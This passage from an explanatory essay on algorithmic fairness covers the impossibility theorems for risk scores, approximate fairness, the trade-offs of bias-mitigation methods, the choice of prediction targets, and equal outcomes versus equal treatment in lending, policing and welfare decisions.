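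Chouldechova also calculates how a gap in false positive rates between groups affects sentences under a simple rule that gives a longer sentence to anyone flagged. If a flag adds 12 months and the false positive rates are 20 and 5 per cent, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.8 months more in the group with the higher rate (0.15 × 12).

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They start from calibration, which means that if a model gives people a risk of 30 per cent, 30 per cent of them have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. The average score in each group then equals its base rate:

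b × y + (1 − b) × x = b

In this equation, y is the average score of people who have the outcome and x is the average score of people who do not. Kleinberg and colleagues also require y and x to be the same in both groups. If y is 0.8, x has to be 0.2 in a group with a base rate of 50 per cent, but 0.05 in a group with a base rate of 20 per cent. The only values that work for both groups are y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The result applies however the scores are produced, including when they are a judge's or a doctor's estimates.

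Both results take the recorded outcomes as given, but faulty records may cause the difference in base rates. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two districts, and that a model flags 400 people in each, 320 of them correctly. The model is equally accurate in both. But if police catch every reoffender in the first district and a random half of those in the second, 80 per cent of flags will be recorded as correct in the first and only 40 per cent in the second. The recorded false positive rates will be 13 and 30 per cent. An auditor could attribute these gaps to an unavoidable conflict between measures when uneven policing caused them.

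### Small gaps on several measures

The theorems rule out exact equality on all these measures at once, but a developer can still close the gap on one of them or make several gaps small. With base rates of 50 and 40 per cent, for example, a model could keep all three gaps under five percentage points. It could identify 80 per cent of true cases in both groups, with 80 and 77 per cent of its flags correct and false positive rates of 20 and 16 per cent.

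Greater accuracy also helps. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, raising v to 95 per cent and t to 90 per cent in both groups would lower the false positive rates from 20 and 5 per cent to 4.7 and 1.2 per cent. The disparity would still be four to one, but it would affect far fewer people.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that there is also a limit when their three conditions hold only approximately. If the conditions hold to within 1 per cent, either the groups' base rates differ by no more than about 10 points or prediction is nearly perfect, with an average score of at least 0.9 for people who have the outcome. The limit is much looser at tolerances that people might accept in practice. At 5 per cent, the base rates can differ by up to 32 points, and if they differ by more, that average score need only be at least 0.68.

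Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners are usually content with approximate equality. They consider gaps in false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy, and calculate what share of all possible pairs of error rates would keep the three gaps within a tolerance g when base rates differ by d:

share = 4g/d − 4g²/d²

With base rates of 30 and 50 per cent and a tolerance of five points, the share is 75 per cent, but this includes useless models, such as one that decides every case by coin toss.

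Bell and colleagues then looked at real data on exams, jobs, loans and diabetes. They asked whether, if 30 per cent of flags were wrong, any set of flagged people of a given size could keep the gaps between groups in false positives, false negatives and correct flags within fixed limits. This was possible at every size for employment in New York, where the base rates for four racial groups ranged from 42 to 50 per cent. It was not possible at any size for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones. Nor was it possible for boys and girls in a Ukrainian exam, although their base rates differed by only six percentage points.

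These experiments show that suitable selections exist, but not that a model could find them, because the search used everyone's true outcome, which no lender or employer has in advance. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) offer more practical evidence in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. They adjusted the outputs of trained models and report improvements on three formally incompatible measures at once, with little loss of performance.

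The price of combining measures depends heavily on the difference in base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove this for selection rates and error rates:

t − false positive rate ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / difference in base rates

The left-hand side is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If base rates differ by 30 points and the two gaps together may total no more than five points, the left-hand side cannot exceed 0.17, so the model will be little better than guesswork. If base rates differ by five points or less, the formula sets no limit. The invented bank could not use this theorem to excuse bias, because its two groups default at the same rate.

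### Whether improving one measure worsens another

People often take the theorems to mean that improving one measure must worsen another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which this is partly true. The base rate is 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. The developer first flags everyone with a calibrated score above 0.50, then lowers the cut-off for group B to 0.30. The flag rates in the table and the last figure in its bottom row follow from the error rates.

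| | Group A, cut-off 0.50 | Group B, cut-off 0.50 | Group B, cut-off 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| False negative rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 49% | 21% | 41% |
| Flags that are right | 73.1% | 68.5% | 53.9% |

The lower cut-off nearly closes the gaps in both error rates and shrinks the gap in flag rates from 28 percentage points to 8. But it widens the gap in the share of flags that are correct, from about 5 points to 19.

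Larger experiments show similarly mixed results. In *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues applied eight correction methods to 32 prediction tasks, including income, credit and reoffending. Across the 256 combinations, a method that narrowed the gap in selection rates usually also narrowed the gap in true positive rates and the average gap in true and false positive rates. But they did not test the share of flags that are correct, the measure for which the theorems predict a conflict. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found that, across 17 methods, the error rate difference often got worse when three other measures improved, though not consistently.

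*Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021) concludes that correcting one measure improves those that tend to move with it and worsens those that move against it. One of its examples of a conflict is doubtful, though, because it sets the gap in false negative rates against "equal opportunity", which usually means the gap in true positive rates. Under that definition, the two gaps are the same size with opposite signs, so shrinking one always shrinks the other.

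The claim is therefore false as a general rule. It is most plausible for particular pairs of measures, and for a model that is already about as accurate as its data allow. Microsoft's old gender classifier was far less accurate than its data allowed, so the company could greatly reduce errors on darker-skinned women while errors on lighter-skinned men stayed close to zero.

Corrections for bias harm people in other groups more reliably than they worsen other measures. In Chen, Li and colleagues' experiments, reweighting raised the disadvantaged groups' average selection rate from 34.8 to 38.5 per cent and lowered that of the advantaged groups from 48.9 to 44.6 per cent. When the researchers applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group, it helped that group without harming the others, and the overall selection rate was about one percentage point higher than when they applied the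 method to everyone. A lender might be able to select more people, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not, and using different procedures for different groups may be illegal.

Correcting for one characteristic can also harm people who share another, as happened to parents in Amsterdam. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen and Sarro, 2023) tested 11 methods and found that correcting for one characteristic reduced fairness on others in 57.5 per cent of cases on average, and in up to 88.3 per cent.

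Corrections can worsen the measure they are meant to improve. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) set separate cut-offs for each group in eight evaluations. The gap in selection rates narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. The five failures with large gaps disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs using data that the model had not trained on, so they were largely a measurement problem. The finding on small gaps is tentative because it rests on only four cases, but it suggests that the last few points may be the hardest to remove.

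### An endless list of measures

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of measures can certify a model as fair if the two groups' data differ at all, even when their base rates are equal. Suppose that two groups of loan applicants have the same average income, but incomes vary more in one group. An auditor who compares only averages will miss this difference. If the auditor also compares how much incomes vary, the groups may still differ in another way, such as the share with very high incomes.

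Developers sometimes try to clean the data by building features that reveal nothing about a person's group, so that any model using them will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if base rates differ, features that hide group membership both overall and among people with the same outcome also contain no information about the outcome. Features that hide group membership only partly can still help predict the outcome.

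This is a very strict idea of fairness, because any difference between the groups' data counts against the model, even if it doesn't affect how the model treats anyone. The remaining differences may also be tiny. In the Compas data, satisfying the two most informative criteria left a difference too small to measure. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that designers should choose measures to suit the people affected, and that the impossibility of exact fairness "does not let algorithm designers off the hook".

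### Preferences that every model needs

The argument from learning applies even when there is only one group. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training cases. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) lists some biases that Mitchell thought useful, including knowledge of the subject and of where the data came from, and a preference for simple rules.

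A model has to favor some predictions over others because past cases alone don't determine what to predict for new kinds of people. Suppose a bank records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes eight possible types, and has lent to only five of them. Each of the other three types might repay or default, so eight different rules fit the records perfectly. For any type the bank has never seen, four of the rules predict repayment and four predict default, so a bank with no reason to prefer one rule to another can do no better than toss a coin. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) proves more generally that, without bias, a learning algorithm does no better on average than random sampling.

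Nobody can remove bias in this sense from a working model, but it differs from a systematic disadvantage to a group. Emory and Grossman's *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* illustrates the distinction with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses it is cheating, but students who build one because their teacher challenged them to roll as many sixes as possible are not. Whether the weighting is wrong depends on its purpose and on how openly it is used. But openness is not always enough, because a lender can publish its rules and still refuse creditworthy members of a minority far more often than other people.

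A neutral-looking preference can cause that kind of harm. At the invented bank, a preference for simple rules favours a single formula that fits the majority. The developer needs some preference, but not that one. A formula with more features or a separate adjustment for part-time workers might fit both groups, and an audit can compare the results. The argument from learning shows that every model has to favour some patterns, but this does not mean the harm must always fall on the same people.

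### Choosing what to predict

People also decide what a model should predict, which records to keep and how to divide applicants into categories. Bano and Zowghi argue that technical fixes are insufficient because they often treat bias as a property of the model, when much of it comes from outside. In their review of reported AI incidents, almost half involved diversity or inclusion. The causes included neglect of these issues during design and deployment, as well as training data with too little variety. NIST also holds, in its report SP 1270 on managing bias in AI, that bias cannot be reduced to zero.

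Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit that starts after an organisation has chosen its objective can give an unfair policy the authority of a technical test. They call this "bias laundering". Their example is the health care algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical need. They want auditors to ask who chose the target, what alternatives that person considered and what justifies using any substitute measure for the real goal.

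The health care case suggests that changing the target can do more than exchange one bias for another, even if every target favours somebody. Hospitals wanted to find patients who needed extra help, and a measure of illness suited that purpose better than costs did. Choosing a target always involves values, but people can still show that a choice fails to serve its designers' own purpose. Data cannot settle disputes over the purpose itself, such as how a welfare office should weigh missed fraud against unjustified investigations.

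### The comparison with human decisions

Human decision-makers also choose goals, rely on categories and generalise from limited experience. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies equally to human decisions. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) likewise say that their analysis of pretrial detention decisions covers people who follow structured rules. Judges and loan officers cannot meet every standard of fairness either, so an algorithm's inability to do so is no reason to prefer them.

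Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the impossibility theorem and the study of the health care algorithm, argues that biased algorithms are easier to correct than biased people. An auditor can run thousands of paired-input tests on an algorithm without the first answer influencing the second. A developer who finds a fault can change what the model predicts and retrain it. By contrast, an employer who finds that recruiters favour some names has to change the habits of many people, who may not know why they made their choices.

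The evidence supports Mullainathan's view of testing more clearly than his view of correction. Studying the health care algorithm required access to its inputs, predictions and target, which companies often refuse to share. Amsterdam's reweighted model did well in tests but badly in use. Even when a system can be corrected, its owner may not do so. UK police forces, for example, lobbied to keep a face-matching setting that they knew was biased.

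The harm from bias also depends on how many employers use the same system. A prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants for one employer, and a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. When many employers buy software from one vendor, the same fault can disadvantage a person at each of them. An algorithm that produces a smaller gap between groups than the average recruiter could therefore do more damage to some individuals, although a successful correction would also reach more people.

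The right way to decide whether to use a system is to compare it with the people it would replace, provided that both are given the same test. But an algorithm that does better than a biased human panel can still be biased, and the panel's faults do not excuse that bias.

### Equal outcomes and equal treatment

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as bias, and would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. One side regards unequal outcomes between groups as bias, or at least as a strong sign of it. The other sees bias only where people with the same relevant characteristics are treated differently. US federal policy has moved towards the second view with Executive Order 14281.

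*Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the whole purpose of a lending system is to treat applicants differently. Refusing people with low incomes is technically the same kind of operation as refusing people of a certain ethnicity, but society accepts the first and condemns the second. If past discrimination lowered one group's incomes, however, a rule based on income passes on some of that disadvantage. People who agree on everything the rule does can still call it unbiased if they care only about equal treatment, or biased if they care about outcomes.

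Corbett-Davies and colleagues show why equalising outcomes may wrong individuals. If the aim is to prevent as much crime as possible while detaining a given number of people, the best rule uses one cut-off for everybody. Equalising several common measures requires separate cut-offs for each race, which they found could reduce public safety substantially in the Broward County data. In the earlier example with cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.30, a person with a 40 per cent risk is flagged in group B but not in group A, and the person in group B has a serious complaint if a flag means jail.

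A common cut-off gives different people grounds for complaint. With both cut-offs at 0.50, people who would not reoffend are almost three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Nobody can identify these people in advance, so their complaint is less visible, but they still lose their liberty. The case for a common cut-off also depends on a score meaning the same thing for everyone, which it does not if records overstate reoffending in heavily policed areas or if thin credit files make one group's scores less precise.

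*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a proof that equal selection rates force a large error on at least one group when base rates differ. For example, suppose half of one group and a fifth of another will default, and a lender refuses 35 per cent of each. The people it wrongly approves will make up at least 15 per cent of the first group, and the people it wrongly refuses will make up at least 15 per cent of the second. Any other common refusal rate would raise the minimum error in one of the groups.

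How much these drawbacks matter depends on the decision. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for jobs or university places but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Lowering the cut-off for group B harms the extra people it flags if they are jailed as a result, but if they are offered tutoring or a nurse's visit, most of them lose little from a mistake and may gain a good deal. Bell and colleagues note that an organisation may even want a large gap between groups, created by deliberately offering more help to a marginalised group.

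### Whether to use a system at all

A system can treat every group alike and still be objectionable. Suppose welfare software wrongly selects 10 per cent of every group for investigation. An audit would find no gap between groups, but thousands of innocent people could face unannounced home visits. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that a statistically balanced system can still serve a punitive welfare policy or a form of surveillance that nobody should have automated. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients and advocates took a similar position.

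This objection requires a decision before anyone builds the system. It does not depend on any theorem about bias, and better data would not answer it. NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk already recommends that organisations decide whether an AI system is appropriate at all, and the EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights. But the Act encourages involving affected groups only "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu want those groups to have a say in a system's objectives before deployment and practical ways to challenge its decisions afterwards.

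Without automation, caseworkers still have to choose whom to investigate, and the objections to home visits apply to their choices too. If the policy itself is the problem, the remedy is to change it, whether caseworkers or software make the selection.
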